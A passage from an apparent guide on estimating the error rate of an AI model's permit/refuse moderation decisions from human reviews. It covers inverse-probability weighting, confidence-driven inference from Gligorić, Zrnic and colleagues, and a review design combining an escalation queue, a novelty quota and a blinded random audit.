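When a team samples groups at different rates, simply adding up the errors can give the wrong overall error rate. With the equal split, reviewers find about 36 errors in one group and 4 in the other, for a total of 40 in 200 decisions. That is 20%, more than twice the true rate.

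To remove the bias, the team gives each reviewed decision a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection:

error rate = (1/N) × the sum of (error / probability of selection)

N is the total number of decisions, and "error" is 1 if the reviewer finds the decision wrong and 0 otherwise. The team reviewed 100 of 1,500 low-confidence decisions, so each reviewed one represents 15. Each reviewed high-confidence decision represents 85. The estimate is 36 × 15 + 4 × 85 = 880 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 8.8%.

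Weighting works only if every decision had some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a group that nobody sampled. Very small chances are also risky. If a decision with a 1 in 2,000 chance is selected and turns out to be wrong, it adds 2,000 errors to the estimate, so the team should set a minimum probability of selection.

### Confidence-driven inference

A team can give every decision its own probability of review instead of forming two groups. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this called confidence-driven inference, which builds on prediction-powered inference. As people label cases, a simple model learns how often the AI is wrong at each level of confidence. The chance of selecting a case is proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it. For a choice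 between "permit" and "refuse", this is the square root of the probability that the AI is wrong.

In the worked example, the square roots are 0.6 for the low-confidence group and 0.2 for the high-confidence group, so each low-confidence decision is three times as likely to be reviewed. A sample of 200 reviews would include about 69 low-confidence decisions, each with a weight of about 21.7, and 131 high-confidence decisions, each with a weight of 65.

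To estimate an average, such as the share of requests that violate the policy, the method computes

estimate = average of [λ × AI's label + (expert's label − λ × AI's label) × reviewed / probability of selection]

A label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and "reviewed" is 1 if an expert saw the case and 0 if not. Lambda, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the AI. Suppose lambda is 1 and the AI refused 1,500 of the 10,000 requests, some with low confidence and some with high. The experts find these errors:

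| Group | Wrong refusals | Missed violations | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 19 | 6 | −13 × 21.7 = −282 |
| High confidence | 4 | 1 | −3 × 65 = −195 |

The estimate is 1,500 − 282 − 195 = 1,023 violations, or about 10%. The experts' corrections cancel the AI's bias, as in prediction-powered inference.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five questions about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, using GPT-4o's labels and 500 human labels. Matching the precision of its estimates with human labels alone would have taken 30% to 319% more of them. Combining the two kinds of label without using GPT-4o's confidence was less reliable, and for both politeness questions it was less precise than human labels alone.

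Relying on GPT-4o's labels alone was much worse. For the question about global warming, the 90% confidence interval never contained the right answer in 100 trials, and the estimate was in the wrong direction. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on the others, with a kappa of 0.57.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was well calibrated on these tasks. If it had been poorly calibrated, choosing cases by confidence could have given a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. Tuning lambda protects the estimate from bad AI labels but not from a bad choice of cases. The method also assumes that human labels are correct and that the mix of cases isn't changing.

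A team can plan the size of such a study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human and AI ratings are needed, given how well the AI's ratings predict the human ones. The method estimates the experts' ratings, using the AI's cheaper ratings as supporting data.

### A design that combines the three

A team with 600 reviews a month for its 10,000 decisions could divide them like this:

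| Part | Reviews | How the team chooses cases | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation queue | 350 | Highest expected harm that a review would prevent | Correcting errors |
| Novelty quota | 50 | Changed clauses, missing precedents, and requests far from reviewed ones | Finding new kinds of error |
| Random audit | 200 | At random, 60 from the low-confidence group and 140 from the high-confidence group | Estimating the error rate |

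The team should draw the audit first, from all 10,000 decisions. If it drew the audit only from the decisions left over from the other two parts, the estimate would exclude many of the hardest cases. If a decision in the audit also qualifies for the escalation queue, one review is enough, and the decision still counts in the audit.

For each case, the software should save the AI's original ruling and confidence, the version of the rule, the part of the design that selected the case, and its probability of selection. In the audit, that probability is 4% for a low-confidence decision and about 1.6% for a high-confidence one. The team will need these probabilities to weight the results later. It should leave the other 400 reviews out of the estimate, for the same reason that Poudyal's queue of ambiguous university policies could not be used to measure the accuracy of the unflagged labels.

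Reviewers should receive all 600 cases in one mixed file, without learning which part each came from. A reviewer who knows that the AI was unsure about a case may expect a mistake, while one who knows that a case belongs to the audit may expect the AI to be right and read the case too quickly. Timing can also reveal the source. If escalated requests need an answer within the hour, the software should mix audit cases in with them throughout the day instead of saving the audit cases for one batch at the end of the week.

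The audit also tests the confidence scores that the escalation queue depends on. In a normal month, reviewers would find five or six errors among the 140 high-confidence decisions. If they found 12, the error rate in that group would be 8.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%, so the old figure of 4% would probably be out of date. The team should then read the 12 cases together. If eight of them involve the same clause, it should spend next month's novelty quota on that clause and escalate decisions under it regardless of the AI's confidence. If the cases have nothing in common, the scores have probably become less reliable, and the team should label a new random sample and set the threshold again.
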